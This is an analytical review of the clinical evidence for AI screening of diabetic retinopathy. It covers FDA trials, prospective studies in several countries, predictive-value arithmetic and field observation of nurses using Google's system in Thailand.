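The EyeArt trial included retina clinics and people already diagnosed with DR, neither of which is typical of first-time screening. For its FDA application, the company narrowed the analysis to 655 people, according to the summary reproduced by Innolitics. Among the 380 from primary care, EyeArt detected mtmDR in 103 of the 110 gradable eyes that had it (93.6 percent) and correctly ruled it out in 526 of the 609 that did not (86.4 percent). Sensitivity falls to 89.6 percent if the five diseased eyes that the software could not grade are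 counted as missed.

The trial provided the least evidence about the setting closest to ordinary use, because only 45 of the primary care patients had enrolled before enrichment began. EyeArt detected all 11 of their diseased eyes, but the lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 74.1 percent.

At ten of the sites, ophthalmologists also examined patients' dilated eyes, which is the usual way to screen for DR in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) compared these examinations with the reading center's diagnoses. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of 170 eyes with mtmDR (20.6 percent), and retina specialists identified 22 of 37 (59.5 percent). EyeArt would have referred 164 of the same 170 eyes and 36 of the same 37.

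The doctors raised only three false alarms among 792 eyes without mtmDR. EyeArt would have referred 105 of those eyes, including some it could not grade. Nearly all the diseased eyes had moderate DR, a grade that can depend on a few small hemorrhages. A reader studying photographs is probably more likely to notice these than a doctor looking into a patient's eye, so the comparison may exaggerate how much serious disease the doctors missed. Several authors also worked for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt. Even so, the results suggest that doctors' examinations, the realistic alternative to software, are much less sensitive than the reading center.

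AEYE-DS has the best combination of sensitivity and specificity in the table, but its trial had the fewest cases of mtmDR. The analysis covered 462 of the 531 people enrolled, and the software detected 53 of the 57 who had mtmDR. The trial required the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 82 percent, and it was 83.3 percent. If the software had missed one more patient, the lower end would have been about 81 percent and the trial would have failed.

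This was a stricter hurdle than IDx-DR had faced. With an interval starting at 81.8 percent, IDx-DR would have narrowly missed it.

The researchers also tested AEYE-DS with two photographs per eye, and it caught one more case but produced 11 more false alarms. Specificity fell to 88.6 percent, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 85.2 percent, below the goal of 87. The product's instructions still allow either method. The company argued that a few extra referrals carry no risk and that most users would prefer the quicker method, with one photograph, anyway. That is reasonable as far as patient safety goes, but unnecessary referrals take up scarce appointments at eye clinics.

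### Why IDx-DR did worse than on stored images

Abràmoff and colleagues offer three likely reasons why sensitivity was 87 percent in the trial, compared with 97 percent when an almost identical version was tested on stored photographs. First, the trial's reference photographs were stereoscopic, covered more of the retina and could show swelling without exudates, while experts in the earlier test graded the same flat images as the software. Second, experienced photographers took the reference photographs, while newly trained staff took the ones the software analyzed. Third, the researchers enrolled patients prospectively, so the sample was less selective than a stored collection.

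The EyeArt trial gives some support to the first reason. Lim and colleagues looked at the seven diseased eyes that EyeArt had wrongly cleared. All were at ETDRS level 35, the lowest level that counts as mtmDR, and in each eye only one of the four widefield views showed any DR. One of the hemorrhages lay outside the area covered by the software's photographs, so even a better algorithm could not have detected it.

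A demanding reference standard cannot fully explain IDx-DR's lower sensitivity, because EyeArt and AEYE-DS scored above 90 percent against similar standards. EyeArt also produced more false alarms, so part of the difference probably comes from where each company set its cut-off. Photograph quality may matter too. Lim and colleagues report that trained ophthalmic photographers took EyeArt's pictures. AEYE-DS did well with newcomers taking the photographs, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity includes IDx-DR's 87 percent. The trials differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed.

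### Company funding and safeguards

IDx, which developed IDx-DR, paid for the system's trial. Abràmoff was a director, shareholder and employee of the company, which also paid consulting fees to the statistician who planned and ran the analysis. AEYE Health sponsored the AEYE-DS trial. The EyeArt trial had some support from the US National Institutes of Health.

Company funding is normal for trials of this kind, but IDx-DR's design created an unusual risk. The clinic's computer sends photographs over the internet to a server, where the software analyzes them. A company with access to that server could watch the results come in or change the software during the trial.

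To prevent this, the outside company that locked the system also held the images and results in escrow and did all maintenance. A separate contract research organization managed the data and audited the practices. The researchers registered the trial beforehand and ran no interim analyses. The statistician who decided when to begin enrichment could not see the software's results or the patients' disease grades.

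These are strong protections against tampering, but the company could still influence choices such as whom to exclude or how low to set the threshold for success. FDA provided a check on this influence by advising on the endpoints and the design. Even a trial with strong safeguards may produce results that don't hold elsewhere, as EyeArt's much lower specificity in London suggests.

### What FDA required and allowed

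IDx applied through FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with no equivalent on the market. The agency had designated IDx-DR a "Breakthrough Device", which entitled the company to a faster review (University of Iowa, 2018). FDA received the application on January 12, 2018, and granted it on April 11.

The decision created a new category, the "retinal diagnostic software device". US federal regulations list it as Class II, the middle of three risk classes, with special controls that every such product must meet. According to FDA's summary, companies must provide clinical data gathered under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals for sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values. They must also supply a training program, test whether the training works, and specify in advance which software changes would be large enough to need a new FDA review.

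Another control requires companies to measure how much results vary between operators and cameras. IDx had three operators photograph 24 people ten times each on two cameras, and 23 of the 24 got the same result every time. In Eyenuk's test, photographs from three operators gave the same mtmDR result for 90.3 percent of eyes. The studies were small and may have included different numbers of borderline cases, so they do not show that IDx-DR is more consistent than Eyenuk's system.

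The authorization allows clinicians to use IDx-DR only with the Topcon NW400 camera, to detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not with diabetic retinopathy. According to Review of Optometry's *Artificial intelligence takes on diabetic retinopathy*, the software is not meant for people who have had laser treatment or eye injections, have symptoms such as blurred vision, or are pregnant.

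The labeling also warns that IDx-DR does not screen for other eye diseases, including glaucoma. In the trial, eleven people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. A patient who assumes a negative result means their eyes are healthy could miss a disease that an ordinary eye examination might have caught.

FDA judged the risk from missed DR to be low. It reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening would give another chance to find it, and that patients should still see an eye doctor every year. The second reason is weak because many people miss the yearly eye examination, so the software may be the only screening they get. None of the special controls requires evidence that people with positive results reach a specialist or that clinics adopt the product.

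The makers of EyeArt and AEYE-DS used a shorter route, called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Both named IDx-DR as that product. FDA cleared EyeArt for use with certain Canon cameras, in eye clinics as well as primary care. The clearance also covers people previously diagnosed with mild DR, whom the original IDx-DR authorization excluded.

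Later changes to authorized systems have needed further FDA review. The FDA separately cleared an updated version of IDx-DR in June 2022 (FDA, *IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022). AEYE Health also needed clearance to use its software with a handheld camera, and obtained it in 2024. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*, the company relied on two prospective studies in which the software had a sensitivity of 92 to 93 percent and a specificity of 89 to 94 percent.

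## Prospective accuracy studies in ordinary clinics

Most prospective studies outside the United States did not use certified photographers or a central reading center. Researchers put a camera and the software into a working clinic and asked one or more eye doctors to grade the same photographs. This is cheaper and closer to daily practice, but many of the studies are small, and "prospective" describes quite different arrangements. In some studies, patients received the software's result before going home, while in others the software processed the photographs long after the visits and nobody in the clinic saw its results.

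### A general practice in Western Australia

Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, ran their own grading system for six months in a practice with four doctors. To their knowledge, nobody had tested such a system in a real clinic before. Two nurses learned to use the camera and software over one to two weeks. The practice saw 216 patients with diabetes in that time, and 193 agreed to take part. A nurse needed 10 to 15 minutes to photograph both eyes, and the system emailed its result to the doctor within three minutes. An ophthalmologist also read every image, and the doctor received that reading if it differed from the software's.

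The ophthalmologist found two patients who needed a referral, one with moderate and one with severe DR. The software flagged both, along with 15 people who did not need a referral. Specificity was therefore 92 percent (176 of 191), close to the 93 percent the team had measured on stored images. But the positive predictive value (PPV) was only 12 percent (2 of 17).

Six of the 15 false alarms came from drusen, pale deposits under the retina that become common with age and look much like hard exudates. The software also misclassified the natural sheen of the retina as exudates. Reflections from a dirty lens and uneven light at the edge of the picture caused other false alarms, in photographs that the automatic quality check had passed. A clinic can clean its lens, but the developers would have to train the software to distinguish drusen from exudates.

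Two cases are too few to measure sensitivity, since finding both is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere between 16 and 100 percent. The paper's confidence interval for PPV, 8 to 18 percent, is much too narrow, apparently because the calculation used all 193 patients instead of the 17 the software flagged. An exact interval runs from about 1 to 36 percent, so most positive results would be wrong even at the top of that range.

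### Why PPV falls when disease is rare

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of people screened who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of screened people whom the software flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. The table applies the formula per 1,000 people screened, using IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2 percent and specificity of 90.7 percent in the US trial.

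| Prevalence of mtmDR | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (as in the trial) | 208 | 71 | 30 | 75% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% |
| 1% | 9 | 92 | 1 | 9% |

The number of real cases falls steeply between the rows, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because most people are healthy in all three. At 1 percent prevalence, the software would need a specificity of about 99.1 percent for even half of its positive results to be correct. The human graders in Singapore's program reached 99.3 percent, but none of the three systems in the US trials came close.

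The Australian software had a lower PPV in the clinic because far fewer of the practice's patients had disease, not because it had become less accurate. About a third of the stored images in earlier tests showed disease, and at that prevalence a specificity of 92 percent gives a PPV of about 85 percent.

Kanagasingam and colleagues describe their 1 percent prevalence as the norm in primary care, but this is doubtful. In the IDx-DR trial, prevalence was 19.4 percent among participants recruited without enrichment, and in the AEYE-DS trial it was 12.3 percent. Those trials used a more sensitive reference standard and a US population, which may explain some of the difference. The two cases that Kanagasingam and colleagues found among 193 people are also compatible with a true prevalence of nearly 4 percent.

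Prevalence is usually lower in repeat screening, since people with serious disease leave the program for an eye clinic. In *Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning*, Bora, Tiwari and colleagues (2023) followed 1,757 Thai patients who had no DR or mild DR at one screening. At the next screening, about a year later, 52 of them (3.0 percent) had moderate or worse disease. At that rate, IDx-DR's PPV would be about 22 percent. A program that buys software based on its first round of screening should therefore expect a larger share of positive results to be false in the second.

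The Australian researchers recommended that an ophthalmologist check flagged images before the practice refers anyone. In their study, the ophthalmologist would have read 17 patients' photographs instead of 193. The check would remove most unnecessary referrals, but patients with positive results would again have to wait for a specialist to read their images.

### Studies in Australia, Zambia and India

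In *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*, Keel, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave the software's report directly to patients. They invited 128 people at two hospital diabetes clinics in Melbourne and Geelong, and 96 accepted. Most of those who declined had recently had an eye test or had one booked. Staff took one photograph of each eye without dilating the pupils, and the whole process took about seven minutes. A grading center read the same photographs and sent its own result within two weeks.

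The paper reports 92.3 percent sensitivity and 93.7 percent specificity "for correct referral". The sensitivity figure reflects 12 of 13 people, but two of those 12 counted because they read a letter chart poorly, a test that didn't involve the software. For retinopathy alone, the software found 10 of 11 cases, and its true sensitivity could be as low as 59 percent. All five false alarms were in people with mild DR. The missed patient had proliferative disease that had been stable since laser treatment. The US trial of IDx-DR excluded such patients.

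Nearly all the patients were satisfied with the automated screening. A month later, the researchers could reach only 55 of the 96, which is a reason to give results on the spot. Of those 55, 43 preferred the automated screening and 12 preferred human grading. Six of the 12 gave a reason, and all six said it was trust. Six of the 55 had never opened the grading center's report.

Bellemo, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence using deep learning*, tested a Singapore-trained system on photographs from Zambia, where a mobile unit had screened 1,574 people with diabetes in five towns of the Copperbelt province. Measured per eye, the system had 92.3 percent sensitivity and 89.0 percent specificity for referable disease. It detected 99.4 percent of eyes with vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy. This is good evidence that a system can work in a population very different from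 the one it was trained on.

This study is weaker evidence about live use. The unit took the photographs in the first half of 2012, but the training images date from 2010 to 2013, so the finished model cannot have existed when the patients came for screening, and no patient received its output. The paper describes the patients as prospectively recruited, but the software was tested on stored images.

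*Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Gulshan, Rajan and colleagues, 2019) reports on 3,049 patients at two Indian eye hospitals. Google's researchers finalized their model in March 2016, a month before the first patient enrolled. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy, or referable diabetic macular edema, was 88.9 percent at Aravind Eye Hospital and 92.1 percent at Sankara Nethralaya. Its specificity was 92.2 and 95.2 percent, respectively. A trained grader and a retina specialist at each hospital read the same images, and their sensitivity ranged from 73.4 to 89.8 percent. A panel of three retina specialists settled disagreements.

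In this observational study, the researchers compared the software's grades with human grades but did not use the software's grades to direct anyone's care. The patients had come to specialist eye hospitals, so the results may not carry over to a family doctor's office.

### Thailand's national program

The largest live test of Google's system ran at nine primary care sites in Thailand's screening program between December 2018 and March 2020 (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study. The software gave its reading and a referral recommendation in real time, though slow internet connections and camera trouble made the nurses' work harder. Regional retina specialists re-read every image as a safety check. The study excluded people already diagnosed with diabetic macular edema or with severe or proliferative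 diabetic retinopathy.

Of the 7,651 patients analyzed, 2,412 (31.5 percent) received a referral for DR, DME, an ungradable photograph or poor vision. In the main accuracy analysis, which covered vision-threatening DR, the software's sensitivity was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who re-read the images. Specificity was 95.4 percent for the software and 95.5 percent for the specialists.

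A separate panel of three US retina specialists provided the reference standard. Neither the paper's abstract nor the commentary published with it, Yuan and Lee's *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), specifies which patients they graded. The confidence intervals suggest that the panel graded far fewer than all 7,651 patients. The interval for specificity extends 1.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, but would extend only about half a point if the panel had graded everyone. Working backwards from the intervals gives roughly 190 patients with vision-threatening disease and 1,000 without it, about a sixth of those analyzed.

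These numbers imply that about 16 percent of the graded patients had vision-threatening disease, as does the published PPV of 79.2 percent. That share is surprisingly high given that the researchers had excluded everyone with a known diagnosis, so disease may have been more common in the graded sample than among all screened patients. If the true share among all screened patients were 5 percent, the software's PPV would be about 51 percent. The published negative predictive value, 95.5 percent, does not fit the other figures, which imply about 98 percent. The researchers may have calculated the two predictive values on different groups.

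If the panel mainly graded cases that the software or a specialist had flagged, the estimated sensitivities of both would be too high, as in the earlier Thai study on stored photographs. The comparison between software and specialists would be less distorted, because both estimates would be raised.

That comparison rests on few patients and few specialists, however. With about 190 cases, the gap between 91.4 and 84.8 percent amounts to roughly a dozen patients. Bora and colleagues, who studied a subset of the same patients, report that only two retina specialists did the first reading for the five hospitals in their study, and two others might have done better or worse.

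Yuan and Lee, ophthalmologists at the University of Washington, point out that the program's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a service that relied on them to check the software might have lower specificity than the study did. They also call better attendance at referral appointments "implied but unproven". Attendance matters because the referral rate was nearly one in three, and specialist clinics in a middle-income country may not have room for so many new patients.

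### Two later trials in New Zealand and Australia

In *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, Vaghefi, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested a New Zealand system. The team, which included staff of the developer, Toku Eyes, recruited people attending the national screening program at a large Auckland hospital service and a provincial optometry practice in early 2021. THEIA identified all 243 patients with referable disease (100 percent sensitivity) and correctly classified 646 of the 657 without it (98.3 percent specificity).

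The clinics were giving priority to high-risk patients after pandemic lockdowns, and the researchers randomly removed some patients with little or no disease to reduce the graders' work. As a result, 27 percent of the final group had referable disease, which favored the results mainly by raising the positive predictive value.

How the study handled disagreements is a bigger concern. Three specialists graded all the images, and a fourth settled their differences. When the software disagreed with the resulting grade, the graders looked at the images again and chose between the two grades without knowing which came from the software. They did not recheck cases where the software and the specialists agreed, so the review could only improve the software's score, as in EyeArt's archive study.

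Counting by patient also hid some errors. The software missed referable retinopathy in four eyes and referable maculopathy in 13, but something else in the same patients' photographs triggered a referral. This is acceptable for screening because the patient still sees a specialist, but the 100 percent figure depends partly on disease being present in more than one place. Seven of the 11 false alarms came from drusen, which had also caused false alarms in Western Australia four years earlier.

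In this trial, the researchers collected the images, removed patients' names and then uploaded the images to THEIA. The software therefore did not run live, and its grades did not reach patients.

A more recent Australian trial did give patients their results, and also had them take the photographs. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 863 people enrolled at five general practices and diabetes clinics between August 2021 and June 2023. According to the Centre for Eye Research Australia's *AI scans accurately detect diabetic eye disease in Australian trial*, participants used an automated camera in the waiting room, then took a printout with a link to their results into the appointment. The clinics referred people with referable DR or ungradable images to an eye specialist.

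The headline accuracy, the share of all results that were correct, was 93.3 percent, but this is a poor guide to a screening test. Judging from the trial's figures, roughly a fifth of the cases screened had referable disease, so software that cleared everybody would be about 80 percent accurate. Specificity was high, at 96.1 percent, but sensitivity was only 83.7 percent, so the software missed about one in six cases of referable disease. It also judged 13.4 percent of images ungradable, slightly fewer than the human graders did. CERA says the improvements needed include fewer missed cases, better image quality and better follow-up of referrals.

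The table summarizes the seven studies. Sensitivity and specificity are for referable disease, except in Thailand.

| Setting | People | How the software ran | Who received its result | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practice, Western Australia | 193 | Live | Doctor | 2 of 2 cases | 92 |
| Two diabetes clinics, Australia | 96 | Live | Patient | 92.3 | 93.7 |
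| Mobile unit, Zambia | 1,574 | On stored images | Researchers | 92.3 | 89.0 |
| Two eye hospitals, India | 3,049 | For comparison | Researchers | 88.9 and 92.1 | 92.2 and 95.2 |
| Nine primary care sites, Thailand | 7,651 | Live | Clinic, for referral | 91.4 (vision-threatening) | 95.4 |
| Two screening providers, New Zealand | 900 | After collection | Researchers | 100 | 98.3 |
| Five clinics, Australia | 863 | Live | Patient | 83.7 | 96.1 |

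### Why the results differ

Part of the spread in results comes from the severity of disease the software had to detect. In Zambia the system did better on vision-threatening DR than on referable DR, as expected, since severe disease is easier to see. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at three Chinese community health centers, where a system called CARE detected 79.0 percent of eyes with more-than-mild DR but only 33.9 percent (38 of 112) of those with vision-threatening DR.

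The Zambian figure appears to be the share of severely diseased eyes that the software referred at all, whereas the Chinese figure is the share that it graded as severe. CARE missed 49 of the 233 eyes with more-than-mild disease, so it must have flagged at least 63 of the 112 severe ones for referral, though it graded many of them too low. That is less alarming than the 33.9 percent figure alone, but a clinic that used the grade to decide who needs an urgent appointment would make many patients wait too long.

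Diabetic macular edema (DME) complicates comparisons further because studies differ on whether it counts as referable disease. Nine of the 15 prospective studies reviewed in *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy* (Uy, Fielding and colleagues, 2023) did not count it. CARE detected only 27 of 57 eyes with DME, and a system that misses edema this often would score better under a definition that excludes it.

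The camera also affects accuracy, especially when it differs from the one that supplied the training images. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested an algorithm that a Singapore institute had developed on photographs of dilated eyes. The test photographs came from a house-to-house survey in India, where field workers used a handheld camera without dilating the pupils. Over 20,489 eyes, sensitivity was 72.1 percent and specificity 85.7 percent. Only 29.6 percent of the eyes that the software labeled referable were actually referable.

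Training a system on the kind of photograph it will read seems to help a great deal. The system in *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* was trained on handheld images of undilated eyes and reached about 94 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity, about the same as human graders. The comparison favors this system somewhat, because its developers trained and tested it on different parts of one collection. Adding a second photograph of each eye to the one centered on the macula raised the AUC only from 0.98 to 0.99.

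A clinic that does not dilate pupils also gets more ungradable photographs when its patients are older. In Keel and colleagues' study, the average age was 44, and the software could not grade either eye in 3 percent of people. In Joseph and colleagues' trial, the average age was 63, and the ungradable share was 13.4 percent. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) excluded 14 percent of its Australian participants because their images were ungradable or missing. Small pupils were the cause for 21 of those 33 people, and cataracts for seven.

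The reference standard in nearly all these studies was a human reading of the same photographs, whereas the US trials used wider stereoscopic photographs. A sensitivity of 90 percent is therefore easier to achieve in an Australian clinic than in a US trial. The number of readers also varied, from one ophthalmologist in Western Australia to three specialists and an arbiter in New Zealand.

### Pooled results

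Reviewers have tried to average over these differences. Uy and colleagues pooled ten sets of per-patient results and found a sensitivity of 95.3 percent and a specificity of 92.0 percent. They excluded ungradable images and included only studies in which human graders had read the same photographs as the software.

The pooled sensitivity looks too optimistic. One Chinese study supplied 40,665 of the 45,785 patients, or 89 percent. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* gives that study's sensitivity for referable DR as 83.3 percent, well below the lower end of the pooled confidence interval, 90.6 percent. Models of this kind assume that true accuracy varies between studies, which limits the weight of any one large study. The assumption is reasonable, but here it gives nine small studies, some with only a handful of diseased patients, more combined weight than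 the study that supplied most of the data.

*Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combined 47 studies published up to August 2025. The pooled AUC was 0.974 for vision-threatening DR, 0.965 for any DR and 0.959 for referable DR. Accuracy for referable DR varied significantly with region, clinical pathway, pupil dilation, image quality checks, sample size, grading criteria, reference standard and type of model. The pooled average is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy in any particular clinic.

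Even software with an AUC of 0.96 can produce mostly false alarms in a practice like the one in Western Australia. Ran and colleagues found that automated screening was cost-effective in high-income countries, but results in middle-income countries were mixed and depended partly on whether patients complied. They found few studies from low-income countries. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues have since tested an offline smartphone-based camera in a general outpatient department in Liberia (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, 2026).

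### Whether accuracy held up

Researchers often conclude from such studies that a system's accuracy on stored images is maintained in practice. The fairest test is to compare the same system's results across studies. The table does this for four systems, although the patients and usually the reference standard also changed between studies.

| System | Earlier sensitivity (%) | Later sensitivity (%) | Earlier specificity (%) | Later specificity (%) |
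|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian system | Not comparable | 2 of 2 cases | 93 | 92 |
| Google, US archive to Indian hospitals | 97.5 | 88.9 and 92.1 | 93.4 | 92.2 and 95.2 |
| CARE, 35 Chinese institutions to community centers | 93.8 | 79.0 | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| THEIA, first version to retrained version | 94–95 | 100 | 61–63 | 98.3 |

Specificity did not fall much for any of the four systems. Sensitivity fell by 5 to 9 percentage points for Google's system and by 15 for CARE. IDx-DR's sensitivity was about 10 points lower in its US trial than on stored images. THEIA's sensitivity improved, but its developers had retrained it in the meantime, and the graders had reconsidered its errors.

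CARE's sensitivity fell and its specificity rose, as happens when a threshold becomes stricter. The new photographs may have produced lower scores overall, so fewer eyes crossed an unchanged threshold. Poor photography is not an obvious explanation, because ophthalmologists took the photographs in dark rooms and the study excluded patients with severe cataracts. Dong and colleagues suspect that some lesions lay outside the single photograph of each eye. They describe the system as safe and reliable, which is hard to reconcile with its missing a fifth of the eyes that needed a referral.

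The claim is stronger if the software is judged against human performance. In India and Thailand it did about as well as, or better than, specialists who read the same photographs. Those specialists missed 10 to 27 percent of cases, so software can lose some sensitivity in the clinic and still match the service it would replace.

The studies had mixed results against a British guideline cited by Uy and colleagues, which sets minimums of 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity and a maximum of 5 percent technical failures. The two earliest Australian studies missed the specificity target. Joseph and colleagues' trial met the sensitivity and specificity targets, but its share of ungradable images was more than twice the limit for technical failures.

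In small studies, accuracy can also appear to hold up by chance. Three Australian studies by overlapping teams tested related systems in similar clinics. Keel and colleagues reported 92.3 percent sensitivity from 13 people who needed a referral. Scheetz and colleagues reported 96.9 percent, apparently from about 32 people with disease. The trial by Joseph and colleagues had many more cases and found a sensitivity of 83.7 percent, with a confidence interval of 78.2 to 88.3 percent that excludes both earlier estimates.

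## Field observation of nurses, patients and equipment

While Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues measured the accuracy of Google's system in Thailand, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used it. They observed and interviewed nurses and technicians at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. This kind of fieldwork can show why a photograph failed, what the nurse did next and how the failure affected the patient, although it cannot measure sensitivity.

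The researchers regularly visited the clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

### How the clinics screened before

Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses took the photographs and made a first assessment. Most felt able to recognize DR but could not judge its severity, so an ophthalmologist or retinal specialist, usually working elsewhere, decided whether to refer the patient.

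How long patients waited for a result depended on the nurse's first impression of the photograph. If it looked normal, the nurse typically emailed it in a batch covering several weeks, and the result came one to two weeks later. If it looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and usually heard back within days. Press accounts reported waits of up to ten weeks, presumably including the time before a batch was sent. Patients whose disease the nurse overlooked therefore typically waited longest, and immediate grading of every photograph would help them most.

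The nurses also hoped to improve their reading of retinal images by comparing it with the software's. Some wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their assessments. One nurse told Beede and colleagues that the doctors "don't believe us."

### Rejected photographs, slow uploads and long trips

The software could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. When it worked, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. But it also checked the quality of each photograph and rejected more than a fifth of them.

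That share is of images, not patients. If each patient had one photograph per eye and a fifth of photographs failed, between 20 percent (if both photographs always failed together) and 36 percent (if they failed independently) of patients would have had at least one rejected. Successful retakes would reduce the number of patients who left without a result.

Lighting was one cause of poor photographs. A pupil narrows in a bright room, so less of the camera's light reaches the retina and the picture comes out dark. Eye drops that dilate the pupil solve this but take time to work. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies from ten countries. Of the 1,052 photographs that the software could grade in a US primary care clinic, only 580 (55 percent) were gradable without dilation.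 Researchers in Germany used light-tight fabric to block stray light. In a Taiwanese hospital, 31 percent of photographs were too poor to analyze even though a trained technician took them all in a dark room.

According to Beede, the software may reject a blurred or partly dark photograph as ungradable because the flaw could hide signs of disease. This is more convincing than the explanation in press accounts, which blamed training with high-quality images. That is probably not the whole explanation, since the 2016 version of Google's system was trained on photographs from ordinary US screening sites and Indian hospitals. If Beede is right, more training would not remove the problem unless the developers also changed how readily the software rejects images.

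Under the original study protocol, patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

The software ran on a remote server, and each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At two photographs per patient, a nurse who waited for every upload could screen at most 20 to 30 people an hour. One nurse said that only ten patients were screened in the first two hours of one morning, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m. That is 12 minutes per patient, of which normal uploads would account for two or three. Retakes and internet outages may explain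 much of the rest.

Nurses also worried that an immediate referral could commit a patient to an expensive trip. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for this reason. If those patients were poorer or lived farther from a hospital, the parallel accuracy study may also have left out some of the people who most needed screening close to home.

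### Setting the quality threshold

Besides its operating point, a screening system has a quality threshold that determines which photographs it grades. A stricter threshold excludes the photographs that are hardest to grade, which usually improves accuracy on the rest but leaves more patients without a result.

Ungradable photographs can cause more unnecessary trips than false alarms do. Suppose 900 of the people a clinic screens do not need a referral. The software cannot grade 20 percent of these 900 and has a specificity of 95 percent for the rest. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, 180 of them make the trip because of poor photographs and 36 because of false alarms. Raising specificity to 99 percent would spare about 29 people the trip, while halving the share of ungradable patients would spare about 85.

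Developers cannot simply lower the image-quality threshold, because poor photographs often come from people with serious disease, as they did in EyeArt's US archive. A system that graded every photograph would wrongly clear some of these patients.

A small hospital study in Montreal shows how much depends on what happens to people without a result. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in a Tertiary Care Hospital*, Antaki, Hammana and colleagues (2024) tested a system called CARA in a silent run. CARA measures features that its developers specified by hand, so it is not a deep-learning system, and a grader employed by the company reviews its output. A technician photographed each eye once without dilating the pupil, and an ophthalmologist who could not see CARA's result examined the patient within a month. The researchers counted DME or any retinopathy,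 even mild, as referable.

CARA gave no conclusive result for 15 of 115 patients (13 percent). Their average age was 69.5, compared with 53.3 for the others. Small pupils, clouded eyes or lack of cooperation explained eight cases. In the other seven, the software either had a processing error or did not reach a decision threshold, so retaking the photograph might not have helped.

Eight of these 15 patients had referable disease, compared with 32 of the 100 who got a result. The numbers are too small to establish that disease was more common among the 15, but the choice of what to do with these patients changes the program's sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

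| Treatment of patients without a result | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 87.5 (28 of 32) | 66.2 (45 of 68) |
| Referred to an ophthalmologist | 90.0 (36 of 40) | 60.0 (45 of 75) |
| Sent home | 70.0 (28 of 40) | 69.3 (52 of 75) |

None of the eight had severe or proliferative DR, but three had DME.

Antaki and colleagues estimated that CARA would save the hospital C$245,635 a year on 5,000 patients. Their calculation includes C$76,765 for patients without a result, but apparently nothing for the ophthalmologist visits that correctly flagged patients would also need. At the study's rates, these visits would cost about C$144,000 and reduce the saving to about C$102,000. The estimate also covers only the health system's costs, not patients' fares or lost wages, the costs that worried the Thai nurses.

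### What Google's team changed

The Thai researchers changed the protocol during the study. Patients with ungradable photographs were no longer referred automatically. Instead, eye specialists reviewed the photographs alongside the patients' medical records. The quality threshold stayed the same, but the change spared some patients a referral and gave specialists more work.

Figures from the accuracy study suggest that such a review could prevent many unnecessary trips. According to Tran and colleagues, the software classified more images as ungradable than the specialists did. The specialists who re-read the images agreed with only 387 of 602 referrals (64 percent), and a separate panel agreed with 236 of 409 (58 percent). However, specialists are scarce in Thailand, and patients whose photographs need review would not get an immediate answer. It is also unclear whether the software or the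 specialists were right about the disputed images. Yuan and Lee list more objective decisions about image quality as a possible advantage of the software, but the accuracy study did not establish it.

The team also considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect photographs better and training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases. Relying on nurses seems riskier, since even the program's regular graders missed many cases in the earlier Thai study of stored photographs.

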